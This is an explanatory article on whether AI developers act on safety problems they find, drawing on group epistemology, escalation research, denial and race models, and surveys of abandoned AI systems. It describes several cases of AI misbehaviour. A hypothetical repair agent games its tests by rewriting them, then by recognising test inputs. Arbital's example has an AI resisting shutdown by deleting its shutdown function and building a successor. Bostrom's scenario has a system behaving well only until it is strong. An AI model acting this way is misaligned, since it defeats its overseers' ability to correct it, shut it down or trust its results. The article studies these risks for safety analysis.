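# Whether AI developers act on safety problems they discover

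## What it means to act on a safety consideration

Artificial intelligence (AI) companies test their systems as they build them, and some tests reveal problems. A safety consideration is a finding or an argument that gives a reason to think a design could cause serious harm. It may be as concrete as a log that shows a model deleting a customer's files, or as abstract as an argument that a certain training method rewards deceit. The design is whatever the developer might have to give up in response, whether an architecture (the basic layout of a model), a training method, a whole model, or a single product feature.

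One employee can know something that the company as a whole does not, so what happens to a warning depends partly on how groups come to know things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Epistemology* describes its subject as the study of how people pursue the truth with the help of other people and institutions, or sometimes in spite of them. The field covers groups such as juries, governments and research teams as well as individuals.

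### The possible responses

Take an invented company that trains an AI agent to repair faulty software. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and the trainers reward it according to the result. Here the agent earns its reward whenever the repaired program passes a set of automatic tests. A tester then discovers that the agent sometimes passes by rewriting the tests. The company can respond in six ways:

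- Abandon: give up the design for good. The company scraps the agent and never trains another one this way.
- Redesign: replace the part that produces the problem. The company retrains the agent with engineers grading each repair.
- Patch: keep the design and change something around it so that the observed problem goes away. The trainers subtract points whenever the agent edits a test file.
- Delay: put off the next step. The launch moves back three months while the testers look further.
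- Restrict access: let fewer people use the system, or let them use less of it. Twenty customers get the agent, on isolated machines.
- Proceed: the agent goes on sale on the planned day.

How a response is classified depends on what counts as the design. For example, a company that switches to human graders has abandoned a training method but kept a product, so a claim that a developer "abandoned" something means little unless we know what it abandoned. A delay is also hard to judge while it lasts, because it must end in one of the other five responses and we don't yet know which.

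Patching is tempting because it is quick, but it can hide a problem that abandonment would remove. Suppose the trainers penalise the agent for editing test files, and it learns instead to write programs that recognise the test inputs and return the expected answers. The count of edited tests falls to zero, so the problem looks solved to anyone watching that count. But training still rewards the agent for passing the tests by any route, and the testers no longer have the one symptom they knew to look for.

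*Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* explains why blocking one unwanted behaviour often leads to a similar one. The blocked behaviour probably scored highly on the system's reward, so the system will often choose the closest alternative still available, which may be just as dangerous. *Patch resistance* gives an example on Arbital, a website that explains AI alignment (the work of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend). Programmers give an AI a shutdown function, and the AI deletes it because it can better achieve its goal by staying on. They penalise deletion, and it writes a new function that restarts it after the shutdown. They penalise running after a shutdown, and it builds a second system to continue its work. Arbital also predicts that a fix developers adjusted until it worked at one level of capability will probably fail at a much higher one.

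These are thought experiments about very capable systems, so they give reason to distrust patches but provide no measurements. Many ordinary software faults stay fixed. Distrust is most justified when the fault comes from what training rewards, as with the repair agent. Even then, abandonment removes only the original source of trouble, and a replacement may introduce another.

### Six questions to ask of a warning

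A warning has to pass through several stages before it changes anything, and six questions help identify the stage where it failed. The repair agent can go wrong at any of these stages.

1. Who noticed? Perhaps nobody. The testers record only the share of tests passed, and no one reads the agent's chain of thought, the text in which a model writes out its reasoning before it acts.
2. Did the warning reach the people who decide? The tester tells her manager, who files it as a minor bug. The executives get a one-page summary with a pass rate of 96 per cent.
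3. Was it believed? The executives hear the finding and ask for three more studies, having accepted the pass rate on the strength of one. This is motivated scepticism: demanding more evidence for an unwelcome conclusion than for a welcome one.
4. What was decided? They accept that the flaw is real and launch anyway, because a competitor launches next week.
5. Was the decision carried out? They order retraining with human graders. The team runs short of graders and quietly keeps the old reward for half the tasks.
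6. Did it last? The retrained agent is slower. Eight months later a new manager brings back the old reward, and the person who remembered why it went has left.

Philosophers disagree about what it would mean for the company to believe the tester. On the simplest account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a group believes something when all or almost all of its members do. Margaret Gilbert holds that a group believes something when its members are jointly committed to believing it as a body, so a company can believe that its agent is safe while most of its engineers privately doubt it. Jennifer Lackey argues that a group's belief is justified only if, roughly, it would survive full disclosure of the relevant evidence and rational discussion of it among the members. Executives who never saw the tester's report may sincerely believe that the agent is safe, but on Lackey's account their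 company has no justified belief that it is.

A meeting can reach the wrong decision even when most people in it have evidence for the right one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains such information cascades with a group of investors, almost all of whom have private evidence that one car maker's shares are the better buy. The first to act is one of the few whose evidence favors another company, and buys that company's shares. The second sees this, gives it more weight than their own evidence, and does the same, and soon everyone is buying the wrong shares. Something similar can happen when executives speak in turn about a launch, if each one takes the previous "yes" as evidence.

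Voting can make a panel inconsistent even when each member is consistent, a problem Kornhauser and Sager described in 1986 for panels of judges. Suppose three reviewers should stop the repair agent if the flaw is both real and serious. The first thinks it is both. The second thinks it is real but minor, and the third thinks it would be serious if it were real but attributes it to a measuring error. Two of the three think the flaw is real and two think it is serious, but only one votes to stop the agent. The panel therefore accepts both premises but rejects the conclusion that follows from them.

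### When stopping is cheap and when it is costly

Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, usually work through five stages, often returning to earlier ones. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text from a very large body of writing, which can occupy a data centre for months. Reinforcement learning then trains it to carry out tasks. During evaluation, testers measure what the model can do and look for dangerous behaviour. The company's own staff then use the model internally. Finally, the company releases it, either as a service on its own machines or by publishing the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

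An architecture is cheapest to abandon before pretraining, when it is only a plan and a few small trial models. Abandoning it after pretraining means paying for another run. Dropping a bad reinforcement learning method costs less, because the developer can return to the copy of the model saved after pretraining and repeat only the later steps. By the time of evaluation, the training money is spent whether or not the company continues, so stopping would lose it the use of the model and time against its competitors. Once the model is in internal use, stopping also disrupts the work of employees who depend on it every day, and after release it affects customers and contracts too. A company can still shut down a released model that it hosts itself, but it cannot recall published weights.

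Developers tend to know least about a design when it is easiest to drop, before pretraining. At that stage they have only arguments and small experiments to go on, and much of what a model does shows up only when many people use it for real work.

Some of the costs are human. *“Carefully Bootstrapped Alignment” is organizationally hard* (2023) discusses a plan to use weaker AI systems to help make stronger ones safe, pausing whenever the next step looks too dangerous. Its author, a former manager, points out that during a pause, staff waiting for instructions make it hard to think, and finding them other work takes up time meant for thinking about the danger. Staff who do not know how a pause would affect them may fear for their jobs and resist it, and researchers who disagree can leave and do the same work elsewhere. The author wants everyone with power in the project, including engineers,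 to treat readiness to stop as one of their main jobs. The author also thinks a company must make getting its organisation right one of its top three priorities, not just its top seven, but admits that this view rests on ten years of trying to change cultures and may not persuade people with different experience. The essay cites Scott Garrabrant's principle, which any release review could use, that nobody should trust a "yes" from a process that could never produce a "no".

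### Yudkowsky's adequate project

Writers on AI risk worried that developers would be reluctant to stop long before companies had advanced AI projects. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the group now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, described a "huge reluctance to say 'Stop'" among people trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. They would lose status by admitting they were not ready to write code, and some had already promised investors returns within five years. In *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a project in which anyone who still objects faces a history of false alarms, a record of smarter systems being safer, an industry with too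 much invested to pull back, and excellent test results. The results are excellent in his story because a weak system with bad goals has reason to behave well until it is strong.

In November 2017, an AI researcher asked Yudkowsky what a good AGI project would need. His institute published his answer, lightly edited, in May 2022 as *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*. He wrote that a project needs trustworthy command, the ability to keep research closed, security against theft, commitment to the common good, "alignment mindset", and enough resources for a lead of at least a year over less cautious competitors. He grades each on a scale from "token" through "improving" to "adequate", and sometimes higher, and counts anything below "adequate" as a failure.

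Alignment mindset, as Yudkowsky describes it, concerns whether anybody notices a deep flaw and whether colleagues take it seriously. At the token level, some of the people in charge vaguely understand that an AI does not automatically do what its owner wants. At the adequate level, the whole project expects alignment to be extremely hard and accepts that this severely limits which architectures it can use. The project also writes down its safety assumptions and monitors whether they hold. Its technical lead can find new kinds of protection and has almost unlimited political capital to insist on them. Yudkowsky writes that somebody will have to notice the unfixable problems before a disaster and find "new deep ideas and not just patches".

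Trustworthy command concerns what happens to the warning after that. The token level requires only that people who oppose the very idea of aligning AGI do not hold power. At the next level, a contract takes control of the technology away from the board and gives it to the researchers who understand the danger. In an adequate project, everyone in command understands the danger, including board members, and the board would not object to the technical leaders keeping the means to erase the disks in case the board suddenly decided to publish the AI. A lead over competitors also matters, because a project without one has little time to stop.

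Yudkowsky argues from his own view of how AGI would arrive, and the document includes no study of real projects that stopped or failed to stop. Its standard for mindset is also hard for an outsider to apply. He concedes that there are no clear instructions for improving on it that do not depend on particular people, and says that in practice a project would more or less have to trust him or his colleague Nate Soares.

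Some replies to the published version questioned its basic design. CronoDAS objected that secrecy breeds groupthink, and that each extra person who understands a project is one more who can say it is about to do something stupid. Two of Yudkowsky's aims therefore conflict, because closed research protects the lead that gives a project time to be careful but also removes possible critics. Ofer noted that even a well-closed project can lose researchers, and what they have learned, to competitors. Mitchell_Porter rejected the larger strategy, in which the first careful project uses its AGI to prevent anyone else from building a dangerous one. He thought this would be unstable, and wanted researchers to work out in advance how to make an AGI with good values and to spread that knowledge widely. Rob Bensinger, of Yudkowsky's institute, answered that working this out would probably take decades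 of experience with working AGI, and that humanity would first have to survive those decades. Raemon agreed that no existing company was ready to deploy AGI safely, but asked which of the proposals anyone could carry out under current conditions.

### The cases nobody sees

A project that followed Yudkowsky's advice on secrecy would leave outsiders little to study, and ordinary commercial secrecy has a similar effect. Most of what outsiders know about safety decisions comes from the companies' own statements or from unnamed people who talk to journalists. A company that cancels a product partly because it is too expensive to run has reasons to describe the cancellation as an act of caution. An unnamed employee may have attended only a few of the meetings, or may give a one-sided account after losing the argument.

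Abandoned projects are hardest to find when nobody announces the decision, as when an engineer drops an idea after a week because it looks unsafe. *To Build or Not to Build?* (2026), a review of why people abandon AI systems or never build them, drew on grey literature (material outside academic publishing) as well as research papers. This broadened the search, but the review could still include only cases that somebody wrote down.

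Publicly known cases can give a misleading estimate of how often developers act on warnings, as two invented examples show. Suppose a company receives 100 serious warnings, abandons the design in 60 cases and mentions 3 of them in public. It releases the other 40 designs, and 20 cause problems that people notice. An outsider counts 23 cases and concludes that the company abandons a dangerous design 13 per cent of the time, when the true figure is 60 per cent. Suppose a second company also receives 100 warnings but likes to publicise its restraint. It abandons 40 designs and announces 30 of them, while only 5 of its 60 risky releases cause problems that people notice. The outsider's estimate is 86 per cent, when the true figure is 40 per cent. A list of known cases can show who passed on particular warnings and who dropped them, but it cannot give the rate at which developers act on warnings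 unless one also knows how the cases came to light.

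## Why organisations doubt bad news about their own projects

Executives who launch a product after a serious warning may have estimated the risk correctly and gone ahead because most of the harm would fall on other people. Or they may have underestimated the risk because they want the product to be safe. A law that makes companies pay for the harm they cause would change the calculation for the first group, but it would have much less effect on executives who sincerely expect no harm.

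### When other people bear most of the harm

Suppose a new AI agent will bring benefits worth 10 if it works safely, and will cause harm worth 1,000 if a suspected flaw turns out to be real. Call the probability of harm p. Going ahead is worthwhile for society only if the expected benefit is larger than the expected harm:

10(1 − p) > 1,000p

This holds when p is below 10/1,010, or about 1 per cent.

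Suppose the developer receives the whole benefit but bears only 5 per cent of the harm, through lawsuits and lost customers. Its loss would be 50, so it gains by going ahead whenever 10(1 − p) > 50p, which is true when p is below 10/60, or about 17 per cent. At a 10 per cent risk, the developer expects to gain 9 and lose 5, while society expects to gain 9 and lose 100. When the risk is between 1 and 17 per cent, a self-interested developer will launch something that society would be better off without, even if its beliefs are perfectly accurate.

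The limit depends on the assumptions. If customers receive half the benefit, it falls to about 9 per cent, and executives who care about strangers will set it lower still. But the developer's share of the harm is probably smallest for the worst accidents, because a company cannot lose more than it owns.

This calculation cannot be the whole explanation, because people also ignore warnings about losses that will fall on themselves. *Groupthink* (Bénabou, 2013) gives two examples. Employees of the energy company Enron held on average 58 per cent of their pension portfolios in its stock. Most never sold, although they could have done so at nearly any point before the company collapsed. Banks that issued mortgage-backed securities before the 2008 crisis kept many of them and took huge losses. Their analysts understood fairly well what a fall in house prices would do to these securities, but thought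 such a fall very unlikely, even after prices had started to drop nationwide.

### A higher standard for unwelcome results

The psychologists Peter Ditto and David Lopez tested in 1992 whether people demand more evidence for conclusions they dislike. Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions* describes one of their experiments. Ditto and Lopez told participants that they were being tested for a dangerous enzyme deficiency, and each participant put a drop of saliva on a test strip and waited. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed colour. Some participants believed that a colour change would mean they were healthy, and others believed it would mean they had the deficiency, so the unchanged strip was bad news for the first group and good news for the second. People who got the bad news took longer to accept that the test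 had finished, were more likely to test themselves again, and rated the test as less accurate.

Decision Science News recounts another of the experiments, in which participants turned over cards with information about a student and judged his intelligence. When they liked the student, they kept turning cards in search of something nice to say, but when they disliked him, they stopped after a few. In both experiments, participants could favour the conclusion they wanted by choosing when to stop looking, without inventing or misreading evidence. The psychologist Thomas Gilovich described this habit as asking whether we can believe a welcome claim but whether we must believe an unwelcome one. A company that runs safety tests also has to choose when to stop looking.

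Experiments that Bénabou reviews suggest that people underreact to bad news about themselves, not to negative information in general. Eil and Rao gave participants several rounds of accurate information about how they ranked in intelligence and attractiveness, and rewarded them for estimating their rank correctly. Participants adjusted their estimates by nearly the right amount after good news but by too little after bad news. This difference disappeared when ranks were assigned at random. Some participants paid to avoid learning their exact score.

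In these experiments, individuals judged themselves. A company has reviewers and written procedures, which might correct the habit of doubting bad news. They might also create more opportunities for it, since each reviewer can ask for one more study.

### Putting more into a failing choice

By the time a tester finds a serious flaw, the developer has usually spent a lot on the design. If the model needs another 10 million dollars of work and will then earn 30 million, it makes sense to finish it whether the developer has already spent 5 million or 500 million. Escalation of commitment happens when people let past spending, or the fact that they chose the project, affect a decision that should depend only on its future consequences.

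In the classic experiment, reported in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, Staw (1976) asked 240 business students to play a financial officer at a declining company. Some of them first chose which of two divisions, consumer products or industrial products, would receive an extra 10 million dollars for development. Others read that somebody else had made this choice. All of them then saw five years of results in which the chosen division had done better or worse than the other. Finally, they divided another 20 million dollars between the two. Students gave far more to a failing division when they had chosen it themselves.

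Later attempts to repeat this result have had mixed success. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers, writing in Economics and Business Review (2021), gave a Polish translation of Staw's materials to 365 people, about 50 per cent more than the original sample. Participants put more money into whichever product was doing better. Whether they had made the first choice themselves had no detectable effect (p = 0.83), and neither did the combination of having made it and seeing it fail (p = 0.70). The experiment had an 80 per cent chance of detecting even a fairly small effect. However, it left out the short justification that Staw had asked students to write if they made the first choice. Writing justifications, as managers in real companies often do, may be part of what ties people to a decision.

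The entry *Knee-deep in the big muddy* in FORRT's catalogue of replications lists this attempt as failed and a 2022 experiment by Schultze and Schulz-Hardt as mixed. A preregistered study, *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), found partial support for Staw.

Across the wider literature, the evidence suggests that past spending probably does keep some bad projects alive. Pooled results from 98 measurements of the sunk-cost effect, the tendency to let unrecoverable spending influence a decision, show that the effect is real on average, although its size depends on the kind of decision. Staw's more specific claim about personal responsibility has weaker support. *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues, 2012) pooled the existing research on escalation because scholars had proposed many explanations over 35 years but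 had done little to compare them systematically. Researchers have also tested ways to reduce escalation, such as giving the second decision to a new person.

A manager may also persist because quitting looks bad. In three experiments with 3,888 participants, Dorison, Umphres and Lerner (2021, *Staying the course*) found that people trusted decision makers more when they escalated their commitment. If that holds inside companies, a manager who privately accepts that a project is failing can still be better off defending it.

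### How denial spreads through a group

Bénabou, an economist at Princeton, built a mathematical model of a group whose members all receive the same bad news. In the model, one member's refusal to face the news can make the others more likely to refuse. This differs from an information cascade among investors because the members have no private evidence and learn nothing by watching one another.

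Each member i either continues to work on the project (eᵢ = 1) or stops (eᵢ = 0). The member's eventual payoff is

Uᵢ = θ[αeᵢ + (1 − α)e₋ᵢ]

where e₋ᵢ is the average choice of the other members. The number θ is the value of continuing, which is high (θ_H) if the first news about the project is good and low (θ_L) if it is bad. The number α is the weight of a member's own choice, so 1 − α measures how far each member's fate depends on the others. Continuing also has a cost, c. The psychological part of the model is that people enjoy hope and suffer dread while they wait for the outcome. Bénabou represents this by adding s times whatever payoff the member currently expects.

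When bad news arrives, a member can accept it or put it out of mind. A member who ignores it remembers the news as good, feels hopeful and carries on working, and later gets the real outcome. This self-deception is limited because people who always ignore bad news know that they do. Remembering good news therefore gives them no information beyond what they knew at the start, that a fraction q of projects are good.

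In a simple example, Ann and Ben are co-founders, and each founder's payoff depends equally on both founders' choices (α = ½). Continuing is worth 20 if the project is sound and −20 if it is flawed, and 90 per cent of such projects are sound. Continuing also subtracts 2 from each founder's payoff, and hope or dread is worth half the payoff a founder expects (s = ½). They then learn from a report that the project is flawed. The table shows Ann's payoff for each combination of choices, leaving out two minor terms in the model (discounting of the future and the effort of suppressing a memory).

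| Ben | Ann | Cost of continuing | Hope or dread | Final outcome | Ann's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| accepts the report and stops | accepts it | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| accepts the report and stops | ignores it | −2 | +8.5 | −10 | −3.5 |
| ignores the report and continues | accepts it | 0 | −5 | −10 | −15 |
| ignores the report and continues | ignores it | −2 | +8 | −20 | −14 |

Ann believes the project has a 90 per cent chance of being worth 20 and a 10 per cent chance of being worth −20, so she expects it to be worth 16. The hope in the last row is half of that, or 8.

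If Ben accepts the report, Ann does better by accepting it too, with 0 rather than −3.5. If Ben ignores it, she does better by ignoring it, with −14 rather than −15. The same is true for Ben, so they can settle into both accepting the report or both ignoring it, although ignoring it leaves each of them 14 worse off. If Ann ran the whole project herself (α = 1), she would accept the report, because accepting it would give her 0 and ignoring it would give her −14. Ben's denial makes the truth worse for her, because it now includes a loss she cannot prevent, but it doesn't make denial any more pleasant.

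Bénabou calls this the "Mutually Assured Delusion" principle. It applies when θ_L is negative, meaning that persistence does damage in the bad case. If continuing would still do some good after bad news, a colleague's optimism makes the news easier to bear, and denial is less contagious. Bénabou calls the useful kind of shared optimism group morale. Realism and denial can both be stable, for suitable values of s, when

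(1 − q)(θ_H − θ_L) < (1 − α)(−θ_L)

The right-hand side is the damage each member suffers because the other members persist. For Ann and Ben, the left side is 4 and the right side is 10.

The same reasoning applies to hierarchies. A chief executive's decision to persist with a project affects an engineer's future far more than the engineer's decision affects the chief executive's, so in the model subordinates tend to adopt their leader's realism or denial.

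Bénabou expects collective denial mostly in projects that use new and complex technology, usually succeed, and have a small chance of disaster. He also expects it where members cannot easily leave because their savings, skills or reputations are tied to the project. AI companies fit the first description well but the second less clearly, since researchers can often find work elsewhere, though many own shares in their employer. The spread of denial also depends on members expecting to suffer from the bad outcome themselves, or caring about those who would. If all the harm fell on strangers she didn't care about, Ann would have little to fear if Ben persisted, and the simple calculation about who bears the harm would explain more of her behaviour.

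Bénabou's model shows that denial could spread among people who each respond sensibly to their own hopes and fears, but it does not estimate how often this happens. When he wrote, no formal study had measured motivated thinking across a whole firm or market, and he relied on official inquiries and case studies of organisations such as NASA and Enron.

### How competition changes the risk a developer accepts

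Competition can push developers to take dangerous risks even when none of them misjudges those risks. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI then succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

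A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

If no team knows anybody's capability, including its own, the reasoning is short. By cutting safety a tiny amount, ε, a team raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to it. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case it now faces an extra risk of ε, which costs it ε/n on average. The teams stop cutting when the gain and the cost are equal, which gives

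s = μ/(en)

or full safety if this comes to more than 1. More teams or more enmity therefore mean less safety. A higher μ means more safety, because skill then decides the race and cutting corners helps less.

Armstrong and colleagues derive separate formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ = 2, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

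| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | Each knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Knowledge of rivals' capabilities makes the race more dangerous, because a team that knows it is behind has a reason to gamble that it lacks if it thinks it might be ahead. When everyone's capability is public, a leader with a lead of Δ over the second team chooses a safety level of Δ/e, where e is the enmity between teams. At that level, the second team gains nothing by taking more risk to overtake the leader. With full enmity (e = 1) and a lead of 0.3, the leader accepts a 70 per cent chance of disaster. This is a reason to want the long lead over competitors that Yudkowsky asked for. Google changed course on chatbots after OpenAI released ChatGPT, a real case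 of a rival's progress suddenly becoming public.

There are exceptions. Extra teams can make the race slightly safer if each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot, because a weak team that gambles is less likely to win. With μ = 4 and enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7 to 4.0 per cent. Public knowledge can also be safer than private knowledge when skill matters little and enmity is low.

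Nobody has measured μ or e for real AI companies, so the percentages are illustrations, not forecasts. The model also assumes that only one team wins, that teams know exactly how much danger each shortcut adds, and that they make no agreements with each other. Real companies can merge or negotiate, and the paper recommends building trust between teams for this reason. Even so, the model shows that when a developer ignores a warning, this is only weak evidence that the developer disbelieves it.

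### Taking a record of fixes as proof of safety

Developers can also go wrong by trusting good results too much. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* describes how this could happen to people who look careful and scientific. In his story, accidents happen as AI spreads, such as a driverless lorry crashing or a military drone killing civilians. Investigators find that the system made an error of judgement. Developers replace it with a more capable system that makes fewer errors, and the accident rate falls. After years of this, objectors have only an argument to set against the safety record.

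That record cannot rule out the system Bostrom feared, which behaves well only while it is weak. Suppose a well-behaved system passes 99 of every 100 tests, and a system with bad goals passes just as many to avoid being shut down. A thousand passes then don't change the odds of which system the developers have. The results are evidence about how clumsy the system is, but not about its goals. Each successful fix also makes the developers more confident that they can fix the next problem, even one of a different kind.

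If good behaviour is no evidence of good goals, developers need other evidence that could reassure them, such as a way to inspect a system's goals directly or a test that the system cannot recognise as a test. Otherwise they could never learn that a system was safe, and a warning that applies whatever the results are would be hard to use in a decision. The argument against relying on good behaviour applies only to systems that can tell when behaving well serves their purposes. For ordinary faults, a long record of fixes is a good reason for confidence.

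### When doubt is warranted

Some warnings are wrong, and developers may be right to doubt them. A common example is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. The company initially withheld the full model, saying people might use it to produce fake news, impersonate others or automate spam. It published a much smaller version first, then larger ones in May and August. It released the full model in November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse so far.

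In this case OpenAI itself raised the warning, its leaders believed it, and they delayed the release as announced. The company released the model in stages, with the full version coming out after nine months. Critics at the time accused it of exaggerating the danger to attract publicity, and complained that other researchers could not check its claims. In August, before the full release, two computer scientists, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own replica of the full model. Defenders replied that a staged release gave people time to study the risks and had few drawbacks, and that misuse of machine-written text was a reasonable worry, even if GPT-2 was too weak to cause much of it.

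The harmless outcome cannot settle this dispute. Under the figures used earlier, society is better off stopping any design with more than about a 1 per cent chance of causing the harm. Suppose a developer stops 100 designs that each have a 5 per cent chance. On average, 95 of them would have caused no harm, so critics could call those 95 decisions false alarms, even though all 100 were correct. A careful developer will therefore build up the record of apparent false alarms that Bostrom expected people to hold against the next warning.

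A developer can also be right that an alarm is probably false and still be wrong to go ahead. Suppose 1 design in 100 has a flaw that will cause serious harm, and a test catches 90 per cent of flawed designs but also flags 5 per cent of sound ones. Out of 10,000 designs, the test flags 90 flawed ones and 495 sound ones, so a flagged design has only about a 15 per cent chance of being flawed. Engineers who say "it's probably nothing" are correct, but society should want the developer to stop even at a 1 per cent chance. The developer in the first example would go ahead, because it would stop for its own sake only at 17 per cent.

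Warranted doubt differs from motivated doubt in that the developer applies the same standard of evidence to reassuring results. Repeating a test only after a failure lets more flawed designs through, though it may seem thorough. If a single test passes 10 per cent of flawed designs and each attempt is independent, a team that allows up to three attempts and accepts the first pass will let through 27 per cent. A team that tests every design three times and goes with the majority result will let through only about 3 per cent, and will also reject fewer sound designs than a single test would.

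Some psychologists argue that much supposedly motivated reasoning is ordinary caution, because a result that contradicts a large body of earlier evidence deserves a closer look. A developer with years of solid evidence for a design may reasonably examine one surprising failure more closely. But experiments have also found that people accept poor evidence when it supports what they already prefer, which caution doesn't explain. A useful check is therefore whether the developer is as strict with a reassuring result that is of similar quality or equally surprising. Developers also have good reason to be stricter with reassuring results, since missing a real flaw can do a hundred times more harm than delaying a sound design.

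Outsiders can rarely make this comparison, because companies seldom publish how many times they repeated a test or why they stopped. A developer that treats every result alike may still accept the 15 per cent estimate and launch a dangerous product, because 95 per cent of the harm would fall on others.

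## What surveys of abandoned AI systems show

Developers abandon AI systems for many reasons besides fear of causing harm. A project may run out of money, lack usable data, or lose the manager who wanted it. If a company drops a risky system for one of these reasons, the decision is weak evidence of how the company would respond to a future safety warning.

### Six kinds of reason for stopping

For *To Build or Not to Build?*, Shreya Chappidi and Jatinder Singh began with what other people had written about stopping. They searched academic databases and the web, looked through the first 50 results from each source, and kept 48 works. References in those works led them to 32 more, and later searches on particular topics added another 80. The lead researcher grouped the reasons these works gave, and the team discussed the groups until it agreed on six:

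- Ethical concerns, such as discrimination, loss of privacy, unsafe use or lost jobs.
- Stakeholder feedback, meaning objections from employees, users, outside experts or activists. This counts as a separate reason when an organisation takes a problem seriously only because somebody objected.
- Development problems, such as missing data, poor performance, or no way to measure what the system should predict.
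- Organisational dynamics, such as new priorities or the lack of a senior backer.
- Resource constraints, including money, computing power, expertise and time.
- Legal and regulatory concerns, such as data protection law or the risk of being sued.

Chappidi and Singh then looked for real cases in two places. One was AIAAIC, a public database of AI incidents and controversies. They searched the developer-response field of its 2,109 entries for words such as "suspension" and "withdrawal", and found 143 cases. They removed 52, including some where the developer had only updated the system or later brought it back. That left 91 cases from 2016 to 2025. In 77 of them, the system was already in use when its owner abandoned it.

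The researchers also ran an anonymous survey, advertised through professional networks such as LinkedIn. Twenty-eight people who worked on AI systems gave usable answers. They described 12 systems that their organisations had abandoned, and 5 that they thought their organisations should have abandoned but had not. Respondents placed only one of the 12 at the deployment stage.

The table shows how many cases involved each kind of reason. Many cases involved several. The last column leaves out the five systems that went ahead.

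| Reason | Database (91 cases) | Survey (17 cases) | Survey, abandoned only (12 cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical concerns | 81 | 3 | 3 |
| Stakeholder feedback | 45 | 8 | 6 |
| Legal and regulatory concerns | 37 | 1 | 1 |
| Development problems | 23 | 14 | 11 |
| Organisational dynamics | 10 | 9 | 8 |
| Resource constraints | 4 | 9 | 6 |

These figures are approximate. The paper's text gives different database counts from its table, with organisational dynamics in 3 cases rather than 10. Its appendix also lists different reasons for one surveyed system, which would change four figures in the last column by one each.

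### How far the counts can be trusted

Chappidi and Singh conclude that organisations often abandon AI systems for reasons unrelated to ethics. The survey shows that this happens, since respondents reported no ethical concern for 9 of the 12 abandoned systems, but it can't show how often. People chose whether to answer and which projects to describe, so the 12 were not a random sample. Even if they had been, the true share of abandoned systems with an ethical concern could still be anywhere from about 5 to 57 per cent.

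The two sets of cases come from different sources, which may explain why ethics appears to matter after release, while data and money appear to matter before it. The database relies on public reports, and a journalist can see a biased result but not a budget meeting. The survey relies on insiders, who know about the budget but may not want to report that their team nearly built something harmful. To test whether the stage matters, researchers could ask insiders about systems they dropped after release. They could also compare the 77 database cases that ended after deployment with the 14 others, a comparison the paper does not make.

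Most of the surveyed systems were also unlikely to do much damage. One summarised notifications for software engineers, and another looked for bad data. A team that drops such a tool because it can't get good data may never have had a safety consideration to ignore.

One of the five systems that went ahead extracted details from leases. The respondent had warned that it would invent some of those details, and the warning reached the person who decided, but the client wanted AI anyway. Most respondents said that their organisations had no formal process for deciding whether to build a system.

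Respondents ticked every reason that applied, and the 12 abandoned systems averaged about three kinds of reason each. A tick does not show whether that reason alone would have stopped the project. Public statements may not show this either. When Stanford University took down the public demo of its language model Alpaca, a spokesperson cited both hosting costs and inadequate content filters. Chappidi and Singh suggest that an organisation may sometimes drop a harmful system because of its cost when it would not do so on ethical grounds.

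### How campaigns against an algorithm succeed

Outsiders can also force the issue. Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues (2024), in *The Fall of an Algorithm*, studied 40 campaigns to make organisations give up an algorithm. Only 24 had succeeded when they wrote, and the other 16 systems were still in use. They divide a campaign into six phases, though some campaigns skip phases or return to earlier ones:

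1. Discovery: outsiders learn that the system exists or does harm. Pittsburgh tried out a crime-prediction algorithm for more than a year before the public heard of it.
2. Diagnosis: critics gather evidence. In Missouri, nurses filled in assessments to help estimate how a proposed algorithm would change the home care of 1,200 patients.
3. Dissemination: they publicise what they have found. Oregon decided to drop a child-welfare algorithm two weeks after an Associated Press story, having worked on the pilot for four years.
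4. Dialogue: the owner answers the critics, or tries to discredit them.
5. Decision: the owner keeps, repairs or abandons the system, or a court or legislature steps in.
6. Death: the owner winds the system down, and occasionally compensates people. The Dutch government paid €30,000 to families whom an algorithm had falsely accused of benefit fraud.

A campaign against an AI system can succeed within days or take years. In May 2023 an activist posted screenshots of Tessa, a chatbot run by the US National Eating Disorders Association, giving advice that could trigger an eating disorder, such as counting calories. A vice-president of the association accused the activist of lying, then withdrew the accusation. Two days after the post, the association announced that it would shut Tessa down. Arkansas took three years to abandon an algorithm that had cut disabled people's home care, and did so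 only after a state court ruled against it.

Johnson and colleagues found that consumer products were abandoned sooner than systems that governments use on people who may not know about them. A stand-alone chatbot is also easier to remove than an algorithm that other procedures depend on. When owners settled complaints privately, they were less likely to fix the problem or abandon the system.

Owners chose to end most of the abandoned systems, but few publicly explained why. Those who did often cited harm. Johnson and colleagues suspect that pressure from shareholders and financial forecasts also played a part that does not appear in public sources.

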